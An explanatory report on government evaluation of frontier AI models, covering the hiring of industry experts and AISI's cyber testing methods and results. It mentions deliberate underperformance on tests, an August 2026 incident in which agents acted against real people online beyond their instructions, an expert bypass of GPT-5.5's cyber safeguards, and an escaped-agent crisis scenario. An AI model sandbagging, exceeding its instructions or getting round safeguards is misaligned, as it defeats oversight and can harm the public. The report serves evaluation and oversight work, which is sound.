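In both the United States and Britain, people who change jobs can generally use the skills and experience they gained in the old one, but not their former employer's trade secrets. A former Anthropic researcher could help a government design a better hacking test, but couldn't hand over the scores of an unreleased model. American law protects someone who tells an official a trade secret in confidence, solely to report or investigate a suspected violation of law. But few laws limit the capabilities a frontier model may have, so a researcher who is worried about a new capability may have no violation to report.

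Firms have also used money to keep former staff quiet. Until May 2024, OpenAI asked departing employees to sign agreements not to criticise it, and warned that those who refused could lose shares they had already earned. It dropped the practice after the press reported it.

Secrecy rules also cover what people learn while working in government. A federal employee who discloses a company's secrets without authority can go to prison. Executive Order 14409 places nondisclosure and "insider-risk" requirements on the government's early access to the most capable hacking models (Federal Register). These rules matter to any firm whose model might be tested by an employee on loan from a competitor.

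### Who pays, and for how long

| Arrangement | Who pays | Usual length | Main conflict rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Secondment from a firm to a UK department | The firm and the department agree on a split | Up to about two years | Civil service rules, with outside interests declared |
| US Tech Force manager on leave from a firm | The host agency, while the firm's share awards continue | One to two years | No work on matters affecting the firm |
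| Officer in the US Army's Detachment 201 | The Army, for reserve duty only | About 120 hours a year | No projects involving the employer |
| Direct hire by AISI | The UK government | Permanent or fixed-term | Civil service rules, including limits on some later jobs |
| Seconded national expert at the AI Office | The home employer, with allowances from the Commission | Six months to four years | Duty to act only in the Commission's interest |
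| Externally funded fellow in a US agency | A non-profit or university, in whole or in part | Often one or two years | Federal ethics rules |

AISI relies mainly on direct hiring. Its early senior recruits included Geoffrey Irving, formerly of OpenAI and Google DeepMind, and Jade Leung, formerly of OpenAI. By 2025 it had more than 100 technical staff and was advertising technical jobs at roughly £65,000 to £145,000 a year. That is high for the British civil service, but Anthropic has advertised research jobs in London at well over £200,000, not counting shares. The American centre receives $10 million a year, about an eighth of AISI's budget, according to *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press report published by ABC News.

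The largest American scheme is the US Tech Force, which the Office of Personnel Management (OPM), the federal government's human resources agency, announced in December 2025. It aims to hire about 1,000 people a year, mostly early in their careers, and to borrow experienced managers from partner companies. The partners include OpenAI, Google's public sector business and xAI; Scale AI, which built the DualChem benchmark, joined later (FedScoop).

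By late May 2026, the Tech Force had hired about 200 people, but only about ten had started onboarding at their agencies. The first manager on leave from a company was due to start at OPM the following week, and at least 15 more were waiting for a placement, according to FedScoop's *Tech Force director says roughly 200 have been hired through the program* (2026). The June executive order directed OPM to expand the programme's cybersecurity hiring.

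Few of these recruits are likely to study frontier models. *US Tech Force*, an analysis by the legal think tank LawAI, finds that the programme concentrates on modernising the government's old computer systems, though LawAI thinks model evaluation would fit the programme's aims. LawAI also suggests sending some civil servants to work at the partner companies for a year or two, so that permanent staff gain knowledge too.

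Borrowing managers from technology firms required a legal opinion, because a criminal statute bars federal employees from taking outside pay for their government work, and these firms pay much of their staff's compensation in shares that vest over several years. An engineer due $600,000 in shares over three years, for example, would receive $200,000 worth during a year in government, which is more than the federal salary for the job. OPM called this problem an "existential challenge" for the programme.

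In March, the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel concluded in *Application of 18 U.S.C. § 209* (2026) that the instalments can continue, because the employee earned them before joining the government. But the opinion assumes that Tech Force members will stay out of any matter affecting their company and won't make policy. It also assumes that the company is large and publicly traded, with a varied business, and it doesn't address start-ups because their share schemes differ. It therefore fits Google or Microsoft better than OpenAI or Anthropic, which were both privately held at the time.

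The requirement to stay out of the firm's affairs is a particular problem for model testing. An OpenAI engineer on loan to the government's testing centre would be most useful for testing OpenAI's models, but could not take part in those tests. The engineer could help test a Google model, but Google might reasonably object to a competitor's employee examining it before release. Testing open-weight Chinese models would cause the least difficulty.

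The Army's arrangement takes much less time. In June 2025 it commissioned four technology executives as lieutenant colonels in a new reserve unit, Detachment 201. They were Shyam Sankar of Palantir, Andrew Bosworth of Meta, Kevin Weil of OpenAI, and Bob McGrew, formerly OpenAI's head of research. They kept their civilian jobs, so their knowledge of the industry stays current. But they serve only 120 hours a year, or three working weeks, which is enough to advise generals but not to run a serious evaluation.

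The AI Office's seconded experts normally come from national governments and other public bodies. They can tell the Commission what officials in Paris or Berlin have learned, but few will have trained a frontier model.

Outside funders also pay for some posts. NobleReach, a non-profit partner of the Tech Force, had placed nearly 50 graduates in year-long public roles by the end of 2025, according to Fortune (2025). In Britain, Meta gave $1 million for a fellowship that places AI engineers in government. Such fellows cost a department little, but the funder can influence which offices receive fellows and what kind of people they are.

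### The removal of Collin Burns

In April 2026, the Commerce Department chose Collin Burns to lead CAISI. Burns had studied how people might supervise models more capable than themselves as a researcher at OpenAI, and had worked at Anthropic since December 2024. The department replaced him before the end of the month with Chris Fall, a former Energy Department official.

Accounts differ on whether Burns had taken up the post. Mitchell (2026), in *Trump Admin Changes Plan to Tap Former Anthropic Researcher*, reported that he was still "in the onboarding process" when Commerce selected Fall. The article was corrected because an earlier version said that Burns would leave CAISI. Mitchell's outlet, The Daily Signal, kept to the corrected account in July in *SCOOP* (2026).

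According to MeriTalk, the Washington Post reported, by contrast, that Burns was the director and that officials asked him to resign. In a letter published by the House Select Committee on the CCP Democrats (2026), Representative Ro Khanna wrote that the administration had ousted Burns "just four days into his tenure". The Associated Press also described him as a director who was hired and fired within days. The two versions may conflict less than they seem to, because new federal employees often spend their first week on paperwork, which a department could fairly call onboarding.

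According to the Post, the reason was that the White House had realised Burns used to work for Anthropic. The company was in a legal fight with the administration after refusing to let the Pentagon use its models for mass domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons, and the Secretary of War had declared it a supply chain risk. The Commerce Department said only that it had decided to move in a different direction.

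Burns had a real conflict of interest. Federal employees normally stay out of matters involving a recent employer for a year unless their agency authorises them to take part. Anthropic had just held back Claude Mythos Preview, and a director who couldn't deal with the company would have missed some of the centre's most important work. But the government could have authorised Burns to take part or given decisions about Anthropic to a deputy. By removing Burns, it lost someone who had just worked at the company whose model it most needed to understand.

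Fall resigned in July, after three months. A Commerce official told Axios' *Scoop* (2026) that his appointment was always meant to be temporary, although the department's announcement in April had not mentioned this. Arvind Raman, the director of NIST, became acting head. The department expected to name a permanent director within weeks but had not done so by early November. By then the centre had lost other staff and stopped publishing its research, according to ABC News.

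In October the administration planned to move three of the centre's senior officials to the White House, according to Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026), which cited The Information. A White House official said coordination with Commerce had been poor. The move might get test results to decision-makers faster, but the centre also needs experienced people to run the tests.

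### Do officials favour future employers?

For decades, economists have studied people who move between government and industry. Officials may go easy on firms that might hire them, but those who want a job in industry may also work harder, because firms want to hire skilled people.

The clearest evidence of favouritism comes from the US Patent and Trademark Office. Haris Tabakovic and Thomas Wollmann studied examiners who left to join law firms that file patent applications in *From Revolving Doors to Regulatory Capture?* (2018). The office assigns applications to examiners largely without regard to which firm filed them, so the researchers could compare how different examiners treated the same firm. Examiners who later joined a firm had granted it roughly 13% to 18% more patents than would otherwise be expected.

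The examiners had also been lenient towards other firms that might have hired them, particularly when those firms were recruiting. Other inventors later cited the resulting patents less often, which suggests that the examiners had approved weaker applications rather than simply recognised good ones.

A study of the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the American financial regulator, provides evidence for the other view. In *The Revolving Door and the SEC's Enforcement Outcomes* (2015), Ed deHaan, Simi Kedia and colleagues followed 336 SEC lawyers who worked on 284 civil cases about misleading accounts. They measured toughness by the damages collected, whether criminal charges followed, and whether the case named the chief executive. Lawyers who later joined firms that defend clients against the SEC had generally been tougher than their colleagues, except for a group based in Washington,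 whose results were more consistent with favouritism. The SEC did not assign lawyers to cases at random, so the best lawyers may have received both the strongest cases and the best job offers.

In *Expertise versus Bias in Evaluation* (2017), Danielle Li studied the review of grant applications to the US National Institutes of Health. Reviewers favoured applications related to their own research, but they were also better at identifying which of those would lead to important work. The benefit of their expertise slightly outweighed the harm from their bias. These reviewers were scientists rather than regulators, but a government choosing between an informed insider and an impartial outsider faces the same trade-off.

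An AI tester's incentives could encourage either thorough or lax testing. Developers pay well for people who can break their models' safeguards, so an ambitious tester has good reason to find as many weaknesses as possible. But a tester who is searching for a dangerous capability and wants to please a firm can stop early. Nobody would notice the attack that the tester chose not to try, whereas the patent office keeps a record of every examiner's decisions. Having a second tester with no ties to the firm continue the search would help.

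A secondee already has a job to return to, so the problem is more loyalty to that employer than ambition for a future job. Fortune (2026) reported that OPM would not put former private-sector employees in a position to make purchasing decisions. That addresses the most obvious way to reward an employer, but a secondee who helps choose the government's tests could also favour the kinds the employer's models do well on.

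### Calling up experts in a crisis

Some proposals would leave experts in their jobs until the government urgently needs them. A LawAI report, *Building AI Surge Capacity*, argues that keeping hundreds of experts on the payroll at competitive salaries would cost too much, and that specialists working in industry have the most current knowledge. It considers crises such as the theft of a frontier model or an agent that escapes and spreads across networks. Officials would need help within days or weeks, but even expedited federal hiring routinely takes three to six months.

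Each of the existing legal routes has a serious gap:

- The Intergovernmental Personnel Act lets an agency share the cost of a borrowed expert with the home organisation, but excludes for-profit companies, and so all the leading frontier developers.
- An agency can appoint a private-sector expert as a consultant, but the consultant may not do work that its regular employees already do.
- Under an authority called Schedule A, an agency can hire people for a wider range of work, but it can't share the cost with their employer.

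Security clearances add further delay. A Secret clearance typically takes several months, and access to the most sensitive intelligence can take more than a year. Many AI experts in the United States can't get either because they are not citizens. Past drug use rules out or discourages others. Short-term recruits may also be unwilling to sell their shares for a few weeks of public service.

LawAI's most ambitious proposal is a national AI reserve corps, whose members would get clearances and train together before any crisis. They would have pay and job protections similar to those of military reservists. LawAI also recommends faster clearances, a new hiring authority, and contracts that keep experts on retainer. Of these proposals, it thinks only the reserve corps might meet the need on its own.

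A reserve wouldn't remove the conflict of interest. If a model escaped from OpenAI, OpenAI's employees would understand it best, and the company would want them for its own response. The government would need their help but would also have to check what they told it. METR and Redwood Research, which did some of that checking after the Hugging Face attack, are non-profits, so an agency might be able to borrow their staff under existing law.

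### When inside knowledge goes out of date

A researcher who leaves a developer in January, spends four months in the hiring process and waits another five for a clearance will start work in October. By then the firm may have replaced the model the researcher knew best, and the researcher's guesses about its next experiments will rest on nine-month-old information. The researcher should be able to rely for longer on knowledge of how the firm makes decisions, which records it keeps and how its engineers search for a model's best performance.

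Governments can refresh this knowledge by hiring regularly, but they will tend to hire from the few firms with the most people to spare. If five of a team's six testers learned their methods at the same developer, they may all try the same tools and overlook the same weaknesses. They may also accept that developer's practices as normal. Excluding one firm's former employees makes this worse, because the team then depends more on the remaining firms.

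## How a government institute tests a model

In April 2026, Britain's AISI published the results of its cyber tests on Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had judged too good at hacking for general release. AISI has described its methods in enough detail for an outsider to follow such a test from the first agreement to the published report. The institute makes most of the scientific decisions, but the firm decides whether the test happens, and usually which version of the model the testers get and how long they can use it.

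### Permission to test

Before release, a frontier model normally runs only on computers its developer owns or rents. A government tester therefore needs the developer's consent or a legal power to demand access. AISI has no such power, so a developer can refuse access or delay it until a few days before launch.

The American testing centre, CAISI, also depends on the developers' consent. MeriTalk's *CAISI enters security testing agreements with Google, Microsoft and xAI* dates the centre's first agreements, with Anthropic and OpenAI, to August 2024. They provided for access to each firm's major new models before and after release. The Congressional Research Service notes that they did not provide for public transparency about the testing.

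In May 2026 the centre announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. It had also renegotiated its earlier agreements to suit the Trump administration's priorities. According to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*, the centre had by then completed more than 40 evaluations, some of them on unreleased models. Developers often supply versions of their models with weakened safeguards or none. The agreements allow testing in classified settings, and evaluators from other agencies can take part.

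Meta was the last major American developer to hold out. In June, *The US is pressing Meta to let it review its AI* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported that the administration was pushing the company to submit its models. The quotation in the title of Hale (2026), *'We hope to sign the agreement soon'*, suggests that a deal was close. *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* (Duball) reported that in September Meta joined Anthropic, Google, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI in a White House commitment that includes independent audits. However, a firm can accept an audit of its practices without letting CAISI test its next model.

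The European Union does have the power to compel access. Under Article 92 of the AI Act, the AI Office can evaluate a general-purpose model if the documents it has obtained are not enough to judge whether the provider is complying with the law, or to investigate a systemic risk, particularly after the act's scientific panel raises an alert. The Commission can demand access through the model's programming interface or by other technical means, including source code, and can appoint independent experts to run the tests. It must give reasons for its request and set a deadline, and it can fine a provider that refuses. But the act's research exemption, which may limit what the Commission can ask about testing, could also prevent it from getting access to an unreleased model.

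An institute can test an open-weight model without its maker's permission or knowledge. Staff can remove the safeguards and inspect the model's internal workings for as long as they like. AISI has tested open-weight models on the same simulated networks as closed ones. But the testers may not have the maker's advice on how to get the best from the model, so a low score could partly reflect their inexperience with it.

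### What each level of access allows

An agreement to provide "access" can mean very different things. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) divides it into access to the model, information about the model, and time. The table breaks down the first two, starting with what any customer gets.

| Access | What the evaluator can do | What the evaluator can conclude |
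|---|---|---|
| Public interface | Use the released model as a customer would, with safeguards and usage limits on | What ordinary users can get from the product. A failure may be the safeguards' doing |
| Version without safeguards | Set the same tasks with the filters off and a model that has no training to refuse | A better estimate of capability and, by comparison with the public version, of how much the safeguards hold back |
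| Visible reasoning | Read the working that the model writes before its answer | Whether a failure looks like a refusal, a mistake or deliberate underperformance |
| Internals | See the probability the model gives each possible next word, study or alter its internal activity, and train it further | A firmer estimate of the upper limit, and some hidden behaviours that questions alone would miss |
| Training information | Learn which dangerous subjects the training data covered and what the firm's own tests found | Where to look for problems, and whether the firm's claims match its records |

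These kinds of access do not replace one another. An evaluator who knows everything about the training data may still miss a hidden behaviour that shows up only in the model's internals, and one who has access to the internals for only three days may not have time to study them.

AISI's *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems* lists what its testers need: a version of the model that never refuses, and the ability to turn safeguards on and off and to train the model further. They also want regular talks with the firm's own evaluators. OpenAI and Anthropic have partly met these needs by giving AISI and CAISI several versions of their safety filters, along with details of how the filters work and their known weaknesses. But Charnock and colleagues found in January 2026 that no outside evaluator had yet tested a closed model with full access to its internals.

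Firms have a reason to limit this access, because an evaluator who has it could work out trade secrets or leak a way to defeat the safeguards. To reassure them, AISI uses a code name for each firm and each pre-release test, and limits information to the staff who need it. Charnock and colleagues suggest that evaluators could study a model's internals through a controlled interface while its files stay on the firm's servers. They think firms could already offer limited access to internals safely.

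### Choosing the risk and building the tasks

AISI first chooses which risks to test for, concentrating on those that could do the most harm and on subjects where a government knows things that others don't, such as the methods of hostile states. Its staff then work out the steps by which a model could contribute to that harm, and design tests for the skills involved. If they are worried about an inexperienced attacker, for example, they might take their prompts from recordings of novices. AISI aims to decide in advance what score would be alarming, so that nobody can move the threshold after seeing the result.

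The simplest cyber tasks are "capture the flag" challenges, in which the model has to break into a computer and find a hidden string of text. A program can instantly check whether the string is right. Ghanem (2025) explains in *Cyber Range Design at UK AISI* that AISI chose automated tests early on partly because it often had only a short time with a model before release. Hackers play these challenges for sport and publish their solutions. A model may have seen those solutions in training, so AISI commissioned new challenges.

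AISI grades tasks by the human experience they require. Apprentice tasks are for people with less than a year in the field, while expert tasks typically need at least ten years. No model could complete an expert task before April 2025. A year later, Mythos Preview succeeded in 73% of its attempts at expert tasks, according to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*.

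Even the expert challenges leave out much of what a real intruder does. Ghanem notes that they mostly use one operating system, Linux, and a handful of computers that can all connect to one another. They have few false trails and rarely any monitoring to evade. Real attackers spend much of their time on exploration, which competition designers avoid because players would find it boring.

AISI therefore built cyber ranges, which consist of many virtual computers running on its own servers and can include different operating systems and internal barriers. One range, "The Last Ones", simulates a company network. The model starts with a foothold inside the network and has to steal sensitive data from a protected database. To do this, it must explore the network, exploit flaws, steal passwords, move between machines and reverse-engineer unfamiliar software. The attack has 32 steps, grouped into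 nine milestones, according to *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026).

When AISI tested Mythos Preview, the network had no active defenders and the model was not penalized for setting off alarms. This made the test network easier to attack than a well-run company's. More than a year earlier, Ghanem had said that evading monitoring was probably the first ability he would want to check. AISI concluded only that the model could attack small, weakly defended networks once someone had given it access.

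A range can also be too easy because its designers planted the weaknesses. AISI left no deliberate route into its hardest range, Zero Energy, and gave it stronger security controls. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (1 December 2026) reports that both OpenAI models succeeded in every completed run with their cyber safeguards off. The older GPT-5.6 Sol never succeeded. Because nobody had planted a route, the newer models must have found attacks that the designers had not set up. The result covers only completed runs, and leaving out runs that stopped early can raise a success rate.

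### Timing human experts

A score of 73% means little unless the reader knows how hard the tasks are for people. Testers can measure a human baseline by giving the same tasks to experts and timing them. They have to decide how skilled the experts should be, whether to let them use the internet, and how to reward effort. An expert who gives up after an hour because the pay is poor will make the task look harder than it is. The firm has little influence on this step, since the institute can finish it before the model arrives.

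Timing experts is expensive, so many baselines are estimates. According to AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, staff timed experts on just over a third of the tasks in its set of self-contained cyber challenges and relied on experts' estimates for the rest. The 20-hour figure for a person to complete "The Last Ones" is also an estimate.

AISI uses these times to calculate a model's "time horizon", the length of task, measured in expert hours, that it can complete with a given reliability. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, an Anthropic model from 2025, the horizon at 80% reliability was 16 minutes. The measure stops working when a model can reliably complete even the longest tasks. Only six of AISI's challenges would take an expert eight hours or more. Mythos Preview completed all six every time, so AISI could tell that its horizon was long but could not measure it.

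### Drawing out the model's best performance

On "The Last Ones", AISI gave each model a simple agent program that let it issue a command, read the result and decide what to do next. The model could use Kali Linux, a standard collection of hacking tools, and process up to 100 million tokens (the word fragments it reads and writes) in each attempt. That is far more than a model can take in at once, so the program condensed the earlier work as it went.

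The institute chooses these tools and limits, though the firm can restrict how heavily testers use its servers. Mythos Preview was still making progress when it reached 100 million tokens, so AISI expects it would have done better with more. For the challenges it uses to estimate time horizons, AISI allows only 2.5 million tokens per task so that staff can compare new models with old ones, though the results then understate what the models can do.

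Testers can also make a model look more capable than it is by adjusting their prompts until it passes a particular task. AISI avoids this by tuning its prompts and tools on one set of tasks and scoring the model on another.

AISI's first-year account describes three tiers of testing. Automated tests take a few days, or one to two weeks with checking and reporting. If they turn up something worrying, staff spend another week or two on customised prompts and new ways of attacking the safeguards. The most thorough tier uses outside experts and sometimes includes studies of how much the model helps people, and it can take several weeks.

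To save time, AISI writes down its methods, scoring rules and a draft of the report before it gets the model. Medical researchers do something similar when they register a trial before it starts, partly so that they can't change the question after seeing the results. AISI chooses the final prompts later, because staff can't know which ones work until they have tried the model.

Safety also limits what testers can do. In August 2026 AISI disclosed that some agents had used the internet to act against real people during a cyber test, well beyond their instructions. AISI says the test covered seven models and 122 runs on two ranges. *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) describes how AISI paused its riskiest cyber tests, then resumed most of its work around the start of October with live monitoring and tighter limits on internet access. AISI had given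 the agents internet access because a real attacker would have it. With less access, the tests are safer but may underestimate what an attacker's agent could do.

### What ten attempts can show

Mythos Preview was the first model to complete all 32 steps of the range "The Last Ones", succeeding in 3 of its 10 attempts. Unless the model cheated, one success proves that it can do the task, but ten attempts give only a rough estimate of how often it would succeed.

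Statisticians express this uncertainty as a 95% interval, a range of true success rates that fit the result reasonably well. If testers repeated the whole exercise many times, about 95% of the intervals they calculated would contain the true rate. For small samples, a common choice is the Wilson interval:

(p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) ÷ (1 + z²/n)

Here p is the share of attempts that succeeded, n is the number of attempts, and z is 1.96 for a 95% interval. For 3 successes in 10, the interval is (0.49 ± 0.34) ÷ 1.38, or about 11% to 60%.

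AISI later tested a newer version of Mythos Preview, which finished the range in 6 of 10 attempts. The interval for that result is about 31% to 83%, which overlaps a great deal with the earlier version's interval. If the two versions were equally good and 9 of their 20 attempts succeeded, chance alone would split the successes at least as unevenly as six to three about 37% of the time. The results on this range alone therefore do not establish that the newer version is better.

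Other evidence does suggest that the newer version is more capable. It also finished a second range, "Cooling Tower", in 3 of 10 attempts, which the earlier version had never done. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 3 out of 10 on "The Last Ones", the same as the first version of Mythos Preview, but equal scores on so few attempts don't show that the two models are equally capable.

More attempts would narrow the intervals:

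| Share of attempts that succeeded | 95% interval after 10 attempts | 95% interval after 100 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0% to 28% | 0% to 4% |
| 30% | 11% to 60% | 22% to 40% |
| 60% | 31% to 83% | 50% to 69% |

If one model's true success rate was 30% and another's was 60%, testers would need about 42 attempts with each to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. Long attempts use a lot of computing power, so institutes rarely run that many. AISI has released a tool, optstop, that repeats a test until the result is precise enough.

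The top row of the table matters most to an official who wants reassurance. A model that fails all ten attempts probably doesn't have a 50% success rate, because a model that good would fail all ten only about once in a thousand tests. But a model with a 10% success rate would fail all ten in 35% of tests, and a patient attacker could keep trying.

When a model scores 0 out of 10, testers can learn more by having a person work alongside it. Ghanem describes sessions in which an expert gives the agent hints between its commands. If the agent succeeds after one hint, officials know it was close to succeeding on its own.

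Even a thousand runs of "The Last Ones" would give a very precise success rate for that network but no direct evidence about a hospital's network.

### Scoring and reporting

On a range, testers can count the steps a model completes as well as record whether it finishes. Mythos Preview completed an average of 22 steps, and the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16. Partial scores give officials some warning. If a model's average rises from 10 steps to 25 over two releases, they can prepare for a complete attack before any model has managed one.

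AISI often has another AI model mark written answers using criteria that experts wrote, and compares its marks with those of human experts. Staff or software also check the records of each attempt for the kind of cheating that Constantin reported.

The records can also show why a model failed. "Cooling Tower" is meant to test whether a model can attack industrial equipment, and the first version of Mythos Preview failed it. But AISI found that the model had got stuck among the network's ordinary office computers, so the failure was little evidence of whether it could attack the industrial equipment.

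AISI aims to give the firm its findings before release, while the firm can still improve the safeguards. A firm that sees a draft can point out real mistakes, such as a wrong setting that left the model without access to its earlier steps. It could also press for gentler wording, or claim that an embarrassing result is a trade secret. *Frontier AI Auditing* recommends that firms have a formal chance to correct factual errors but no undue influence over the conclusions. The terms of these arrangements are rarely public, so a reader usually can't tell which changes a firm asked for or whether it could have stopped publication.

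The institute has its own reasons to withhold information. If AISI gave a firm every task and scoring rule, the firm could train its next model to pass. Publishing some findings would also help attackers or reveal what the government knows about them. AISI's public report on Mythos Preview left out task details but gave the number of attempts, the token limits and the main differences between the ranges and real networks, so readers can judge the headline result.

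### How a firm can shape the result

A firm can limit what testers find by giving them little time. AISI and Apollo Research, a private evaluator, had less than a week with Claude Sonnet 4.5 before its release. The EU's Code of Practice treats at least 20 working days as appropriate for most evaluations, and Charnock and colleagues found no frontier developer that had given outsiders longer. In a week, testers can run tasks they have already prepared and find obvious weaknesses. They can't do the most thorough testing, which takes AISI several weeks, and they may not have time to repeat a test that went wrong.

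The firm may also supply a version that differs from the one it releases, though not necessarily on purpose. Developers often keep improving a model until launch, and a longer testing period gives them more time to change it. For example, an official who had seen only the results for the first version of Mythos Preview would have thought that the model couldn't finish the "Cooling Tower" range. AISI has considered doing most of its testing on an earlier, similar model, but it isn't clear how similar the two would have to be. An easier precaution is to record exactly which version the testers had and repeat a few of the hardest tasks on the final one.

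Limits on use can have the same effect as limits on time. If a firm accepts only a certain number of requests an hour, the testers may have to choose between a few long attempts and many short ones. A few long attempts would leave wide confidence intervals, while short ones might end before the model reached the difficult steps. If the institute publishes a score without stating these limits, readers may mistake the effect of the firm's restriction for a weakness in the model.

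A firm that trains a model on tasks like the institute's will raise the model's score without necessarily making it better at real attacks. AISI tries to prevent this by writing its own tasks and asking firms to guarantee that they won't record what the testers type. The testers normally use the firm's servers, so they have to take much of that guarantee on trust.

A government would worry more about the opposite trick, in which somebody manipulates a model to fail particular tests while keeping the underlying ability. AISI's first-year account raises this possibility. Someone who saw only the answers might be unable to tell such a model from one that really lacks the ability. Further training can sometimes bring out a hidden ability, and researchers have had some success in detecting deliberate underperformance from a model's internal activity, mostly on open models. Testers can't do the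 same on a closed model unless the firm gives them access to the model's internals.

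## How accurate government tests have been

By the end of 2026, AISI and CAISI had published enough results for outsiders to check some of them against later tests, other evaluators' work and users' experience with the models. Most of the known errors are underestimates, partly because these are easier to expose. A second team can show that a score was too low by giving the model more computing time and seeing it succeed. Showing that a score was too high would require watching the model fail against real, well-defended networks, which few people are able to do.

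### Claude Mythos Preview

When Anthropic announced Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026, it claimed "a leap" in finding software flaws and in writing exploits, which turn a flaw into a way of breaking in. CSIS's *Beyond Autonomous Attacks* says the model had reportedly found and exploited previously unknown flaws in every major operating system and web browser. Some critics called the restricted release a marketing exercise and compared it with 2019, when OpenAI judged its much weaker GPT-2 too dangerous to release, according to The Decoder's *Claude Mythos can autonomously compromise weakly defended enterprise networks end-to-end*.

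AISI's first results that month supported part of Anthropic's claim. The model scored 73% on expert challenges and completed the full attack on the 32-step range in 3 of 10 attempts. On the two easiest levels of challenge, however, it did about as well as GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6. The ranges had no active defenders, so AISI could not say whether the model could attack a well-defended system.

These results understated the abilities of the model that Anthropic's partners were using. AISI had tested an early version, but the roughly 50 companies with access had received a stronger one on 7 April, according to *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) by the research organisation Epoch AI. AISI reported better results for a newer version in May, including 6 complete attacks in 10 attempts. For about a month, the best public evidence from any government described a weaker model than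 the one in use. Epoch AI thinks some people saw little difference between Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 because they were comparing GPT-5.5 with the early version.

Epoch reviewed the public evidence in June. It combined about 15 cyber benchmarks, most of which test exploit writing, into one index. The stronger version of Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025, with a 90% interval of three to 13 months. GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead, with an interval of one to five months. Epoch concluded that Anthropic's claim about exploits was right.

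Epoch's index includes AISI's own challenges and ranges and a benchmark that Anthropic built, so it is not a fully independent check on either organization. Some of the largest jumps came from these tests, and others came from two newer benchmarks, ExploitBench and ExploitGym. The agreement between Epoch and AISI is therefore weaker evidence than it would be if they had used entirely separate tests.

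Anthropic's claim about finding flaws is harder to judge. Epoch found that the number of serious flaws recorded by 21 notable organisations was 142% above its 2025 level in April and 262% above it in May. But Anthropic had promised its partners up to $100 million in free use of the model. If the partners had spent as much searching with an older model, they might have found many of the same flaws.

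The closest thing to a fair comparison was a test on curl, a widely used program for transferring data. Its maintainers had reportedly already searched the code with several AI tools. Mythos Preview found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms, and the lead maintainer saw no evidence that it was better than the earlier tools. But this was one program, and the earlier searches had left few flaws to find.

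XBOW, a security company, found a clearer gain when it compared models directly. Mythos Preview missed 42% fewer flaws than Claude Opus 4.6, according to The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model to clear all cyberattack*. XBOW also said that giving GPT-5.5 more time often produced equal or better results for less money. Epoch thought Mythos Preview was better at finding flaws mainly because it raised fewer false alarms and better judged which flaws were serious.

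AISI's ranges couldn't have settled this question because their designers had planted the weaknesses. Officials would have been right to read AISI's April report as a minimum estimate of the model's hacking ability, but the evidence didn't show what the model could do for a software company, or against one with good defences.

### How fast cyber capability is growing

AISI also estimates how quickly models are improving, which matters to officials judging how long they have to prepare. In November 2025 it estimated that the length of cyber tasks that frontier models could complete was doubling every eight months. In February 2026 it revised this to 4.7 months. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then substantially exceeded both trends.

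AISI bases the estimate on models' time horizons at 80% reliability, meaning the length of task a model can complete 80% of the time. A model's success rate usually falls as tasks get longer, and AISI finds the horizon by fitting a curve to this decline. It does this for each model that was the most capable of its day, then fits an exponential curve to the horizons by release date. If the best model in January had a horizon of 15 minutes and the best in September had a horizon of an hour, the horizon would have doubled twice in eight months, a doubling time of four months.

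The revision makes a big difference to planners, because a horizon that doubles every eight months grows nearly threefold in a year, while one that doubles every 4.7 months grows nearly sixfold.

With so few models, one unusual release could distort the trend. AISI checked by leaving out each model in turn, and the February estimate stayed between 4.1 and 5.0 months. Other groups' data show similar rates. AISI calculates from METR's data that horizons in software engineering have doubled about every 4.2 months since late 2024. Lyptus Research, a safety research firm, worked with ten security professionals and found a doubling time of 5.7 months for cyber tasks since 2024, according to The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find*.

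This agreement suggests that AISI didn't make a simple mistake, but Lyptus used METR's method and a limit of two million tokens per task, close to AISI's 2.5 million. If such limits hide some of the progress, both groups will miss it.

AISI's *More compute, more capability*, published in July, found that raising the token limit from 2.5 million to 50 million increased the estimated time horizon of the best models from about two hours to 14. It also made the trend among models from the previous year about 60% steeper, because newer models make better use of the extra tokens. That would shorten a doubling time of four months to two and a half. AISI now thinks the doubling rate depends partly on the token limit that testers choose.

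The 14-hour figure is also uncertain. In May, the longest task in AISI's set would take an expert 12 hours, so a 14-hour horizon probably depends on extending the curve past the tasks that models had attempted.

In December, AISI described a "rapid advance" since April, after two OpenAI models solved its hardest range. That result doesn't translate into a doubling time, because the range isn't among the tasks AISI uses for its trend. AISI has never offered the trend as a forecast, but the November figure was overtaken within six months, and an official who had treated it as a forecast would have expected to have more time.

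### GPT-5.5's safeguards

Before OpenAI released GPT-5.5 in April 2026, AISI tested the model's safeguards and hacking ability. The testers found a general way past the cyber safeguards after six hours of expert work. OpenAI said it had fixed the problem, but AISI could not verify the final configuration, according to Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026).

AISI's finding was correct for the version it tested, but how well it described the product customers received is unknown. If OpenAI's repair worked, readers of AISI's result would have thought the released model was weaker than it was.

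OpenAI said outside testers had confirmed that the final version blocked every verified high-severity bypass. This is evidence that the company had dealt with the known bypasses, but weaker evidence that another six hours of expert work would have found no new ones, which is what a government would most want to know. Transformer's Shakeel Hashim argued that the public had only OpenAI's word to go on, though he accepted that the repaired safeguards might be sound and that the company's monitoring and account bans gave some further protection.

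An AISI retest would have settled much of this. Without one, officials knew how long experts had taken to break the original safeguards, but had no comparable figure for the version on sale.

### How far DeepSeek V4 Pro lagged

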